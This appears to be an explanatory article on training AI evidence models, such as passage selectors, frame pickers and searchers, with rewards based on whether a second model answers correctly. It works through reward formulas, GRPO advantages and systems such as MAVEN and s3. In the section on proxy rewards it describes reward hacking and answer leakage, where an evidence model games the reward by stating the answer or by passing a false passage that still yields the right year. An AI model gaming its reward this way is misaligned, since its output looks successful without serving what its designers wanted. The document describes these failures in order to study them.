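# Rewarding evidence by whether another model answers correctly

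## What does it mean to reward evidence by another model's answer?

Rewarding evidence by another model's answer is a method for training an AI model to find or write material that helps a second model answer questions. The second model answers using the material, a program checks its answer against the correct one, and the first model receives a reward if the answers match. Researchers have trained models this way to pick passages from search results, pick frames from long videos, and write captions for images.

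The *evidence model* is the model being trained. It produces the *evidence* by selecting passages or frames, or by writing captions, explanations, hints or reasoning steps. A separate *answering model* receives the evidence and answers the question, and its success determines the evidence model's reward.

Take a question with a known answer: in what year did the Iron Bridge in Shropshire open to traffic? The answer is 1781. One turn of the loop goes like this:

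1. The evidence model receives the question and twenty passages from a search engine, and picks three.
2. The answering model receives the question and those three passages, and writes an answer.
3. A short program compares this answer with "1781". A match earns 1, anything else 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the evidence model so that picks like the successful ones become more likely and picks like the failed ones less likely.

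Step 4 is *reinforcement learning*. The model produces its own outputs rather than being shown ideal ones, a rule scores each output, and the algorithm shifts the model towards the high-scoring ones. Several recent systems use *group-relative training* (GRPO), which samples multiple outputs for the same input and compares each one's score with the group's average. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026), for example, draws several sets of passages for each question and gives each set to the same answering model. *K-frames* (2025) does something similar with video. The evidence model picks clips, a second model receives frames from those clips along with the question, and a fixed rule turns the second model's output into the reward. K-frames does this only with multiple-choice questions, where the reward is most reliable.

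None of the four steps in the loop requires anyone to label the good passages or frames, although some systems train on such labels first.

### Why not label the evidence, or have a model grade it?

Labels for good evidence are scarcer than labels for right answers. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) had about 1.58 million beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer on aspects such as look and smell. Only 994 of the reviews also had marks showing which sentence dealt with which aspect. For questions that need several documents, the labels usually come from crowdworkers, who write a question over a chain of documents and mark the paragraphs that support the answer (*Can David Beat Goliath?*, 2026). A reward for retrieving the right documents needs such marks for every training question.

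Human annotators may also leave relevant sentences unmarked. *CURATOR* (2026), which does train on human evidence labels, therefore treats an unmarked sentence as non-evidence only if its data procedure has verified that status, and labels the others uncertain. Relevant sentences are easy to miss when there are many candidates, as in one *CURATOR* example request with 128 candidate sentences, of which 2.3% (about three) are supporting evidence.

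Even complete labels would record what a person found relevant, which may not be what a model can use. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran four open models with and without individual passages and called a passage useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. On two of their datasets, only about half of the human-labelled passages were useful to a given model by this test. A passage could fail because the model already answered correctly without it, or because the model could not use the text. Human labels still did well. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the small model Llama 3.1-8B got 58% right with the top twenty search results and 70% with the human-labelled passages. It got 80% right with passages that had individually helped it, but that figure is a ceiling because selecting those passages required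 the correct answers to the test questions.

Search engines have traditionally aimed for *topical relevance*, which is whether a document is about the subject of the query, because it is easier to label than usefulness. A passage on how workers erected the Iron Bridge in 1779 is on topic but may lead a reader to the wrong year. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, trace the distinction between relevance and usefulness to the information scientist William Cooper in 1971, and argue that relevance won out for decades because usefulness to a human reader was hard to observe. When the reader is a language model, one can measure usefulness by checking the model's answer.

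How closely a document's relevance matches its usefulness to a model is partly an empirical question. In *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025) had a Llama-3-8B model answer search queries with and without retrieved documents, and compared the improvement with human assessors' relevance ratings of those documents. The correlation was positive but small, and it shrank as the number of documents grew. They measured answer quality by similarity to the relevant documents, not by correctness, and a crude similarity score may itself weaken the correlation. The result is therefore only suggestive, and it covers only one small model.

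The other alternative is a *judge model*, which reads the evidence and rates it directly. A judge needs no known answers, and its designers can ask it about qualities that a right-or-wrong check misses, such as clarity. But the evidence model then learns to produce whatever the judge favours. A caption writer, for example, can score well just by writing long or short captions, which is why *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scores captions by a text-only model's answers instead. Judges can also be poor at predicting what will help. When the four models in the study of model-specific usefulness tried to pick the passages that would help them, the best method for each reached an overall F1 of only 50 to 54. (F1 is a 0–100 score that combines the share of picks that were right with the share of helpful passages found.) Those models were prompted but not trained for the task, so a better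 judge is surely possible.

In practice, people combine annotations with feedback from the answering model. *From Label Priors to Task Evidence* (2026), on choosing video frames, describes label-based rewards as biased by the annotation and correctness rewards as sparse, because a whole set of frames receives a single reward. Its selector starts from annotations and then refines its choices with a signal from the answering model. K-frames also begins by imitating annotations.

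### What the reward stands in for

A right answer is a *proxy reward* for evidence, a measurable score that training uses in place of the goal its designers care about. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy in a way that does not serve that goal. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, describe it as a model exploiting loopholes to maximise the reward function used in training while doing badly on the true one, which is often unavailable.

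Evidence has no single true reward, because people who ask for "good evidence" may want it to be true, sufficient for the answer, what the answer actually rested on, or understandable to a person. Checking the final answer measures none of these directly.

Truth is the clearest example of a quality that this reward doesn't require. If the question asks what year the Iron Bridge was built, a passage that gives the right year but the wrong river and architect still earns full reward, as long as the other model answers correctly.

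With sufficiency the trouble is that the answering model may fill gaps from memory. Its *closed-book accuracy*, meaning how often it is right with no evidence at all, can be high: Llama 3.1-8B got 36% on Natural Questions without any passages, and 76% on the quiz questions of TriviaQA. An evidence model that returned useless passages for TriviaQA could collect the reward about three times in four, as long as the passages did not throw the answering model off. One remedy is to reward the *gain*, the answering model's score with the evidence minus its score with a baseline. Where the baseline is no evidence, this is

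gain = accuracy(question, evidence) − accuracy(question alone).

The baseline can also be ordinary search results. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a search model for how much it improves answers over plain retrieval. Either way, the gain is still a proxy. It removes credit for what the answering model could do anyway, but it can still reward the false passage with the right year.

It is harder to tell whether the answer depended on the evidence, because a correct answer does not show which part of the text produced it. When the evidence is a chain of reasoning steps, it is also unclear whether the evidence model used those steps itself. They might be enough for the answering model to reach the answer even if the evidence model reached it another way.

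The reward does not measure whether a person understands the evidence. Lei and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they assumed a short selection of words is interpretable, and they optimised for short selections. The study of model-specific usefulness also lists purposes that its correctness measure leaves out, such as letting a reader trace a claim to a source. Evidence can serve that purpose even when the model would have answered correctly without it, in which case the evidence's gain is zero.

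One loophole is *answer leakage*, where the evidence states or signals the answer instead of supporting it. If an evidence model writes only "the answer is 1781", the answering model can copy the year and both look successful. Leakage can be hard to tell from good evidence, since a good passage about the opening of the bridge will also contain "1781". The difference is that a good passage gives a reason to believe the year.

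The opposite failure is a reward that barely changes with the quality of the evidence. If the answering model does about as well with poor evidence as with good, the reward provides little training signal, however honest the evidence model is. The answering model's *sensitivity* is how much its performance depends on the quality of the evidence.

### Four choices that shape the results

Designers first have to decide whether the evidence model selects text from the source or writes its own. A model that only selects text cannot invent facts, but it can leave out a sentence that would have changed the answer. A model that writes can compress, explain and connect facts that no single passage connects, but it can also make things up or leak the answer.

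Methods also differ in whether the evidence model *sees the question*. Passage and frame selectors normally do, because they select for relevance to the question. *ReFoCUS* (2025), for example, chooses frames conditioned on the question and rewards sets that raise a second model's confidence in the correct option over the wrong ones. An evidence model that sees the question may be able to solve it, in which case the evidence only needs to convey the solution. Hiding the question, as CapRL does from its caption writer, largely prevents this. But the evidence then has to cover everything somebody might ask, and most of it will be irrelevant to any one question.

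The answering model may be *frozen*, meaning that training leaves it unchanged, or it may *train jointly* with the evidence model so that each adapts to the other. In *HFS* (2025), for example, a frame selector and the video model that answers both score the frames, and training pulls the two sets of scores together. With joint training, the answering model may learn to rely on signals that mean nothing to anyone else. A frozen model cannot learn such signals, and it lets developers use a commercial model they cannot retrain, which is one of the advantages Jiang and colleagues claim for s3. However, the evidence model can still adapt to the frozen model's quirks. The usual check on both problems is a *held-out answering model*, which is not used to compute the reward and only tests whether the evidence helps other models.

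Finally, the reward can go to evidence for the *correct* answer or for an *assigned* one. Nearly everything above assumes the correct answer. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) gave each evidence model one answer option to support, right or wrong. This needs no answer labels for the questions the evidence model trains on, and it means the best available case for a false answer counts as good evidence.

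### Where the idea came from

The basic arrangement is a decade old. Lei and colleagues wanted neural networks to give *rationales*, short extracts from the input that justify a prediction. One network picked words from a beer review, and another predicted the star ratings from those words alone. Both trained together to minimise

(prediction error)² + λ₁ × (number of words picked) + λ₂ × (number of breaks between picked and unpicked words),

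where the two λ weights set how strongly to favour short extracts and unbroken phrases. Because the picks are all-or-nothing choices, the algorithm sampled a few selections per review and made the low-cost ones more likely, much as in step 4 above. For a beer's appearance, 96% of the words it picked fell inside sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, against 81% for a network that weighted words by attention. That is an impressive number for a system that never saw a rationale in training. It is also a check of topic. It does not establish that the words justified the rating.

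*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the method to produce rationales automatically for use as labels, because collecting them from people at scale is expensive.

Arumae and Liu (2018), in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, extended the idea from ratings to questions. The standard way to train a system to highlight key text in a news article was to label each word by whether it also appeared in a human editor's summary. This mislabels paraphrases and leaves very few positive examples. Arumae and Liu instead blanked out a word in each summary sentence ("The first vials of an ____ vaccine should land in Liberia Friday") and rewarded highlights that let a second network fill in the blank. The highlighting model did not see the questions. Arumae and Liu also added rewards for length, unbroken phrases, and word pairs shared with the editor's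 summary.

Their follow-up, *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019), measured how well the answering network did with no text at all. When the blank was a name, the network got 16% right with no text and 46% with the full article. When the blank was the sentence's main verb, the full article barely helped, raising accuracy from 35% to 36%, although a selection of the words that the article shared with the human summary raised it to 45%.

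They also tested the highlights on people, which few early papers did. Crowdworkers filled in blanks correctly 62% of the time with highlights from the question-rewarded system, 54% with highlights from a version trained only on the word labels, and 87% with the human summaries. Each system was tested on a different set of twenty articles, so some of the eight-point difference may be luck. The question-rewarded system was also rewarded for sharing words with the human summaries, while the label-trained version was not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the questions from the effect of that extra reward.

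## How is the second model's answer turned into a training signal?

The loop in the previous section gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Designers can instead use the probability that the answering model assigns to the right answer, an average over several tries, or the improvement over a baseline.

An invented example makes these easier to compare. The question is "In what year did the bridge that Thomas Pritchard designed open to traffic?" Passage A says that Pritchard designed the Iron Bridge. Passage B lists the opening years of a dozen Shropshire bridges. Passage D describes workers erecting the Iron Bridge in 1779, and makes that wrong year more likely as an answer. Suppose the answering model gives the right answer, 1781, with these probabilities:

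| Passages given | Probability of the right answer | Natural logarithm | Gain over no passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0 |
| A | 0.22 | −1.51 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.85 | −0.16 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.15 |

### Four reward formulas

Let q be the question, e the evidence, a* the known answer and y the answer that the answering model writes. Binary correctness is

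r = 1 if y matches a*, otherwise 0.

This needs only the text of the answer, so it works with a commercial model that returns nothing else. But the result of a single try depends heavily on luck. With passage A alone, the reward is given 22% of the time, almost as often as with no passage.

Asking n times and averaging reduces the luck:

r = (number of right answers) / n.

CapRL, the caption-writing system, averages over repeated answers in this way. Smaller differences take more tries to detect. Four tries each are roughly enough to tell A and B together (0.85) from B alone (0.25), because the difference is then about twice its standard error, the typical error from sampling. Telling A alone from no passage, a difference of 0.02, would take about 3,300 tries each.

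The third formula skips the tries and uses the model's own probability for the known answer:

r = p(a* | q, e), or its logarithm.

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To score a known answer, a program feeds the model the question, the evidence and the answer, then multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Taking the logarithm of the result changes how much each gain or loss counts. The gains from A and B total 0.65 in probability, over four times D's loss of 0.15, but in logarithms the total gain and the loss are nearly equal (1.45 and 1.39). A logarithmic reward therefore puts much more weight on avoiding misleading passages than a reward based on probability does.

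The fourth is the gain from the previous section, calculated with any of these scores instead of accuracy. The last column of the table shows the gain in probability over a baseline with no evidence.

### Fitting a retriever to the likelihoods

The older way to learn from such scores is to train a *retriever*, the part of a search system that finds passages, to agree with the answering model about which passages are useful. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, did this with a frozen language model. For each stretch of text x, the retriever fetched 20 documents. A softmax formula converts its similarity scores s into shares that add up to one:

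P(d) = exp(s(d, x)/γ) / Σ exp(s(d′, x)/γ).

The language model then read each document separately. Its probability of the correct continuation y gave a second set of shares:

Q(d) = exp(p(y | d, x)/β) / Σ exp(p(y | d′, x)/β).

The sums run over the fetched documents, and γ and β, both 0.1 in training, set how strongly the shares favour the top document. Training adjusted the retriever to reduce the KL divergence between the two, a measure of mismatch that is zero when they agree:

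loss = Σ P(d) log(P(d)/Q(d)).

If the candidates were A, B and D, the retriever's target Q would be about 39%, 53% and 7%.

Shi, Min and colleagues tuned the retriever on 800,000 passages of ordinary text, using half of each passage to search and the other half as the text to predict, so they needed no questions or labels. They then tested the retriever on questions, with OpenAI's Codex as the answering model. On Natural Questions, Codex got 40.6% right with no documents, 44.7% with the untuned retriever and 45.5% with the tuned one. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding documents rather than from tuning. Tuning helped more with text prediction, the task used to train the retriever. Averaged over eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, retrieval improved prediction by 4.7% without tuning and 7.7% with it.

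In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) trained the language model as well as the retriever. Their preferred target makes each document's share proportional to the probability the language model assigns to the right answer given that document, so A, B and D get about 42%, 48% and 10%. They compared this target with three other ways of getting a signal from the language model, including one based on how much attention it paid to each document, and found no systematic difference. Having some signal did matter, because freezing the retriever while they adapted the system to new tasks lowered scores by roughly three to five points on average. They also warned that when the output is long, its probability may barely change from one document to another.

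An intermediate approach is to learn from comparisons. Börschinger, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Answering for Machine Reading*, swapped one piece of evidence at random, checked whether the answering model's probability of the right label rose, and trained a selector to predict whether it would. They called the signal from a single known answer unbiased but noisy. They also tried reinforcement learning, but their model learned only to copy the underlying system's top answer.

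Fitting shares to likelihoods requires a list of candidates short enough to score one by one. Twenty passages can form 1,140 different sets of three, and there is no complete list of possible captions. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring only the outputs that the evidence model produces.

### Group-relative training with numbers

Suppose the evidence model draws eight sets of passages for one question, and the answering model is right with six of them. Group-relative training gives each set an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training pushes the evidence model towards that set or away from it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard formula:

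advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With six rewards of 1 and two of 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each successful set gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each failed set gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. The positive and negative values cancel, because six times 0.58 equals two times 1.73, up to rounding.

Rarer outcomes have a larger effect on training. The advantage of a right answer is √(wrong/right), and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to show that a rare success gets disproportionate weight. A single success among eight answers has an advantage of 2.65. That is useful if the evidence model has found the right passage, but not if the answering model guessed. In the invented example, eight useless sets that leave the probability of a right answer at 0.20 would produce exactly one lucky success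 about a third of the time, and training would strongly reinforce whichever set it was. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the six-of-eight case would be +0.25 for right answers and −0.75 for wrong ones.

Under this formula, subtracting the closed-book score does not change which of the eight sets training favours. The score is the same for all eight, so subtracting it lowers each reward and the mean by the same amount, and Bay and Yearick show that any such constant cancels out. A designer can still use the gain over no evidence to choose training questions or to compare results between questions.

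### When every set gets the same reward

If all eight sets succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the evidence model learns nothing from the question. The model may still change slightly, because many systems add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that this penalty still acts. But the penalty carries no information about which evidence is better.

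If each set succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of eight identical rewards is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is 10% at p = 0.75 and 66% at p = 0.95, so the problem grows as the evidence model improves. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that training therefore concentrates on questions at the edge of what the model can do.

This can waste a lot of computation. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on a collection of 215,608 maths problems with known success rates. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports measured rates of 28% to 45% in actual training runs on maths. In both cases the trained model answers the problems itself, so the figures are only a rough guide to evidence training, where groups can also be unanimous because the answering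 model ignores the evidence.

One remedy, used in DAPO, is to discard unanimous groups and sample again (*EP-GRPO*, 2026). Another, used by He and colleagues, is to add made-up rewards to the group so that its standard deviation isn't zero. They reported accuracy gains of four to six points on maths, but acknowledged that the method biases training. The bias looks more worrying when evidence is being rewarded, because their formula gives every member of an all-correct group a positive advantage. If the answering model had memorised the answer, training would reinforce all eight sets of evidence, including the irrelevant ones.

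A mixed group can also be uninformative. An answering model that splits its probability between two answers will produce some right and some wrong ones even when all eight sets are equally good.

### Passages that help only together

In the invented example, suppose the evidence model picks A first and then B. Adding A raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.22, a gain of 0.02. Adding B raises it from 0.22 to 0.85, a gain of 0.63. If each passage's reward is the gain from adding it, B gets almost all of the reward. But removing A from the final pair lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.25, a drop of 0.60, so A was nearly as necessary as B and got little credit only because it was picked first.

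*Credit assignment* means working out how much each part of a successful attempt contributed. *Leave-one-out* credit is the drop in probability when one passage is removed from the final set, which is 0.60 for A and 0.63 for B. These add up to 1.23, although the pair raised the probability by only 0.65, because leave-one-out counts the joint contribution twice. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, fixes this by averaging a passage's gain over every possible order of adding the passages. It gives A 0.31 and B 0.34, but the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of passages. Leave-one-out takes much less computation, and its main weakness is duplicates. If the final set contained two copies of A, removing either one would not lower the probability, so neither would get credit.

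Scoring documents one at a time, as REPLUG and Atlas do, misses how useful A and B are together. They score 0.22 and 0.25 alone, so a vague passage that scored 0.30 would outrank both. In *Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) object that earlier methods treat documents as independent, when real systems often have to gather an answer from several. Their selector picks an ordered list of five documents from twenty. They sample eight lists per question, weight each by the probability of the right answer given the whole list, and train the selector to make the heavily weighted lists more likely. They show that this closely resembles reinforcement learning with the weight as the reward. Their system beat the best earlier one on Natural Questions by 45.8% to 40.7%, but they also trained the answering model, so the result does not isolate the effect of scoring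 whole lists.

Some evidence suggests that the criticism matters less in practice than in the example. Izacard and colleagues compared four signals, including a leave-one-out score, which measured how much worse the language model predicted the answer when one document was removed from the set. This score averaged 43.7 with 64 training examples and 50.8 with 1,024, while one-by-one scoring averaged 45.7 and 51.0 and required less computation. However, the tests were single-fact questions, dialogue and fact-checking, where a system may seldom need to combine documents.

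Rewarding a whole set at once has the opposite flaw. If the evidence model picks A, B and D and the answer is still right, D is rewarded too, even if it didn't help.

### MAVEN: a reward for each action

In *MAVEN*, Gao and Marttinen (2026) tried to solve both problems by rewarding each step separately. Their evidence model reads a long document and builds a list of evidence. It can add a passage, drop one, or write a link explaining how two passages support the answer together. It then answers the question itself. During training, a second, frozen model, the small Qwen3-4B, only supplies the probability of the known answer given the current list, without writing an answer.

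Let ℓ(E) be the average negative log-probability per token of the known answer given the list E, so that lower is better. The value of the list is the fraction by which it reduces this number compared with an empty list:

V(E) = (ℓ(empty) − ℓ(E)) / ℓ(empty).

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If "1781" is a single token, the invented example gives V = 0.06 for A, 0.14 for B, 0.90 for both and −0.86 for D.

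The reward for adding a passage combines its immediate gain with leave-one-out credit at the end:

add reward = 0.6 × (change in V when added) + 0.4 × (loss in V if removed from the final list).

The formula limits the first term to between −0.3 and 0.3. It sets the second to zero if the passage is not in the final list or if removing it would help. Passage A, added first, receives 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.34, nearly all of it leave-one-out credit. Passage B receives 0.52. The reward for dropping a passage is the resulting change in V, within the same limits, so it is positive for removing D and negative for removing A from the final pair. The reward for a link is the pair's *synergy*, the value the two passages have together beyond their separate contributions. For A and B, this is 0.90 − 0.06 − 0.14 = 0.70. A correct final answer receives 1. Training compares each action with others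 of the same type in the group, so it can discourage a bad addition and encourage the drop that corrects it within one attempt.

Gao and Marttinen trained three models on 9,000 questions and tested them on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "labelled evidence" column shows the better of two versions that were also rewarded for selecting passages marked as relevant in the training data.

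| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | Correct answers plus labelled evidence | MAVEN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.7 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 48.8 |

MAVEN also led these versions on two other long-document benchmarks, by about two to five points on average. A reward computed from another model's probabilities beat one computed from evidence labels, even though the labels identify the right passages directly. The best label-based version used the same add, drop and link commands, so the commands alone do not explain the difference.

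MAVEN still used evidence labels, both to build the 2,000 demonstrations that taught the commands and to filter the training questions. Gao and Marttinen removed questions for which a single passage provided over 80% of the full evidence's value, so the training data favoured a method that rewards combinations of passages. The trained model also answers the questions itself, so the scores in the table do not show that its evidence would help another model.

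Removing parts of the reward from the Qwen2.5-14B version suggests what each part does. Accuracy fell most without the add reward. Without the link reward, the final list contained less of the necessary evidence, and without the drop reward it contained the most misleading passages. The most informative variant calculated the add, drop and link rewards from the final list alone and scored substantially below the full method, so when credit is given seems to matter as well as the use of probabilities. Replacing the scoring model with Qwen2.5-7B changed the LongBench v2 scores by at most 0.2 points, although both scorers come from the same family.

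### Correctness or likelihood?

Unlike the sparse correctness reward, likelihood is *dense*, meaning it can register a small improvement after every passage. Each score also takes less computation, because the answering model reads a known answer instead of writing a new one. Under Gao and Marttinen's limits, each attempt needs at most about 21 scores, and the scoring model reads only the question and selected passages. Averaging four written answers for each of eight sets requires 32 answers per question, and these may be long if the answering model reasons before it answers.

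The noise in the correctness reward is mostly luck in the second model's answers, so averaging over more answers reduces it. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for how often a noisy reward still pushes training in the right direction, for an output whose quality differs from the group average by a typical amount. If the noise is twice as large as the real differences among eight evidence sets, the formula gives about 70%. Averaging four answers per set halves the noise and raises this to about 86%. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, which yes-or-no rewards fit only roughly.

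Scoring by likelihood avoids this randomness, but its errors do not average out. A model that would naturally write "New Year's Day 1781" may give the bare "1781" a low probability even when the evidence is excellent. The program also scores the known answer without letting the model reason first, so it may undervalue evidence that helps only after several steps of reasoning. The scoring model's prior knowledge also affects the result. To test this last problem, Gao and Marttinen scored the right answer only against similar wrong answers and an option to abstain. LongBench v2 accuracy rose from 43.5% to 44.1%, which is too small a change to conclude much from. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities and a known answer short enough to have one obvious wording.

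Dense rewards almost never tie, so unanimous groups still produce nonzero advantages, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. If the right answer's probability ranges only from 0.981 to 0.983 across eight evidence sets, the advantages are as large as if it had ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the evidence model may learn from meaningless differences. Dr. GRPO avoids this by skipping the division.

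The two rewards can also be combined, as in MAVEN. Gao and Marttinen varied the balance between them on 120 LongBench v2 questions. Accuracy was highest when the reward for a correct answer had the same weight as the add, drop and link rewards combined, and it fell when either side had more weight.

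## Does the method work when the evidence is selected from existing material?

In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023), Ma and colleagues trained a small model to turn questions into search queries, and rewarded it by how well a frozen language model answered from the results. Later systems extended the idea to repeated searches and to selecting documents from the results or frames from a video. They usually beat ordinary search, or evenly spaced frames, by several points. The reward's contribution to this improvement is less clear, because other signals often do about as well and few experiments change the reward alone.

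### s3 trains the searcher and freezes the answering model

In s3, the search system of Jiang and colleagues, the evidence model is a searcher built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The answering model during training is the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which stays frozen. In the main configuration, the system handles a question like this:

1. It searches Wikipedia with the question itself, and the searcher picks useful documents from the results.
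2. The searcher writes a new query and gets eight more documents.
3. It picks up to three of them.
4. It stops, or goes back to step 2, for at most three turns.
5. The answering model reads the question and the picked documents, and answers.

The answering model never sees anything the searcher wrote, so the searcher can influence the answer only through which documents it finds and picks.

The reward is a gain over ordinary search:

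reward = accuracy(question, s3's documents) − accuracy(question, top three results for the question).

Each response gets an accuracy score of 1 or 0. A program first searches the response for the known answer. If the program doesn't find it, a language model judges whether the response contains it. Jiang and colleagues removed yes/no questions from training because the program would find "true" inside "not true".

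They also removed every question that the answering model already got right with ordinary search results. This left 70,286 of 169,615 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one document. The second term in the formula is zero for every remaining question, so the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The comparison with ordinary search therefore affects training only by determining which questions the searcher trains on. Training also never penalises the searcher for making the model miss questions it would have got right with ordinary search, although starting each search with the original question probably limits such losses.

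Training s3 took 20 steps of 120 questions, or about 2,400 examples. It used PPO, an older algorithm related to group-relative training that estimates the expected reward with an extra network instead of a group average. Training took 114 minutes on five A100 GPUs, while Search-R1, the main rival, used 170,000 examples and took 3,780 minutes on the same hardware. The filter accounts for some of this efficiency, since it removes questions that ordinary search already solves. Filtering takes little work, though, because at the rate above, screening about 5,800 questions would yield 2,400 hard ones.

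### What s3 achieved

Search-R1 trains a single model to search and answer, and rewards it when its answer exactly matches the known one. Jiang and colleagues compared its searching with s3's by giving the documents it found to the same frozen answering models that s3 used. They also tested IRCoT, which prompts an untrained model to alternate between reasoning and searching. The table shows the average percentage of right answers on six sets of general questions, with a different answering model in each column.

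| Source of the documents | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude 3 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | 31.3 | 34.5 | 38.9 |
| Ordinary search, top three | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| IRCoT with a 7B model | 51.6 | 53.1 | 54.0 |
| Search-R1-7B | 54.0 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| s3 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.9 |

s3 beat ordinary search by seven to eight points with every answering model. Only Qwen2.5-14B had supplied rewards in training, so the other two are held-out answering models, and s3 helped them as much. That is good evidence that the searcher did not merely learn the quirks of one model. All three answering models date from 2024, however, and a model that remembers more may have less to gain. Claude 3 Haiku already got 50.3% without any documents when prompted to reason step by step, almost the same as with ordinary search and no such prompt.

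s3 leads Search-R1 by only one to two points on average. On MuSiQue, a hard set of questions that combine several facts, Search-R1's documents scored three to four points higher with all three answering models. The paper also gives two different scores, 52.4 and 55.1, for what appears to be the same s3 configuration on another of the six sets, so a one-point difference in the average is weak evidence that s3 is better. The results better support the claim that s3 roughly matched Search-R1 with about a seventieth of the training data.

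s3 also worked on medical questions without any medical training. With Claude 3 Haiku answering and a collection that included medical papers and textbooks, it averaged 76.6%, against 74.6% for ordinary search and 71.8% for Search-R1.

### How much of s3's improvement comes from the reward?

The results table doesn't include s3's own loop with an untrained searcher. The closest comparison is IRCoT, which uses a model of the same size and also searches several times. s3 beats IRCoT by about 4.5 to 5 points, but the two systems also differ in their prompts and in how they pick documents, so the reward may account for only part of that gap.

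Most of the accuracy seems to come from better search queries, and selecting among the documents they find seems to add little. When Jiang and colleagues passed on everything the searches found, accuracy fell on four of the six datasets but rose on the other two, by nearly four points on one of them. On average, selection raised accuracy by about 0.4 points. Its main benefit was that the answering model read only between a quarter and two-fifths as much text.

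The results also depend on how the program checks answers. Jiang and colleagues averaged 58.9% when they used their own combined check as the reward, but only 50.5% with exact matching, slightly below ordinary search. A frozen answering model tends to reply in full sentences, such as "The 44th President of the United States was Barack Obama", which exact matching marks as wrong if the expected answer is "Barack Obama". Exact matching accepted only 15.8% of the answers that human annotators judged correct, while the combined check accepted 96.4%. Search-R1 can use exact matching more easily because it also trains the answering model, which can learn to give bare answers.

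A searcher can also do well without any reward from an answering model. DeepRetrieval, another of the baselines, trains a smaller model to write queries that find documents containing the answer. It used BM25, a keyword search engine, and raised Claude 3 Haiku's average by 8.2 points, from 44.1% to 52.3%. s3 used E5, which compares the meanings of texts, and improved on ordinary E5 search by 7.8 points. These figures do not show that the two rewards are equally good, because a weaker search engine leaves more room for improvement. A fair comparison would train the same searcher with the same search engine under each reward.

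### Agentic-R combines correctness with relevance

A searcher like s3's writes better queries for an existing search engine. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the search engine's retriever. The retriever serves a search agent, a language model that reasons, searches several times and then answers. Here the retriever is the evidence model and the agent is the answering model, although the agent also writes the queries.

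This arrangement complicates the reward, because the agent's intermediate queries have no known answers. To answer "In what year did the bridge that Thomas Pritchard designed open?", an agent may first search for "bridge designed by Thomas Pritchard", and the dataset only says that the final answer is 1781. Liu and colleagues therefore scored each of 20 candidate passages in two ways:

- **Correctness.** The agent continues from that point with only that passage as the search result, searching again if it wants to, until it gives a final answer. The passage scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.
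- **Relevance.** A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the candidates and rates how well each one answers the intermediate query, from 0 to 100. To help it, the same model first infers an answer to the intermediate query from the agent's search history and the known final answer.

They ranked passages by correctness and used relevance to break ties. The top passage became a positive example if it led to a right answer and had a relevance of at least 60. If no passage met both conditions, they discarded the query. Lower-ranked passages became negative examples.

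The retriever then learned by *contrastive training*, which pulls the query x towards the positive passage z⁺ and away from the others:

loss = −log [exp(sim(x, z⁺)) / Σ exp(sim(x, z))].

The function sim measures similarity, and the sum covers the positive and all the negatives. The query includes the user's original question, which helps the retriever favour passages that are useful for answering it.

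Liu and colleagues first trained the agent by reinforcement learning with the retriever fixed, then used the improved agent's queries to train the retriever. They repeated this cycle once. A third cycle slightly lowered the scores.

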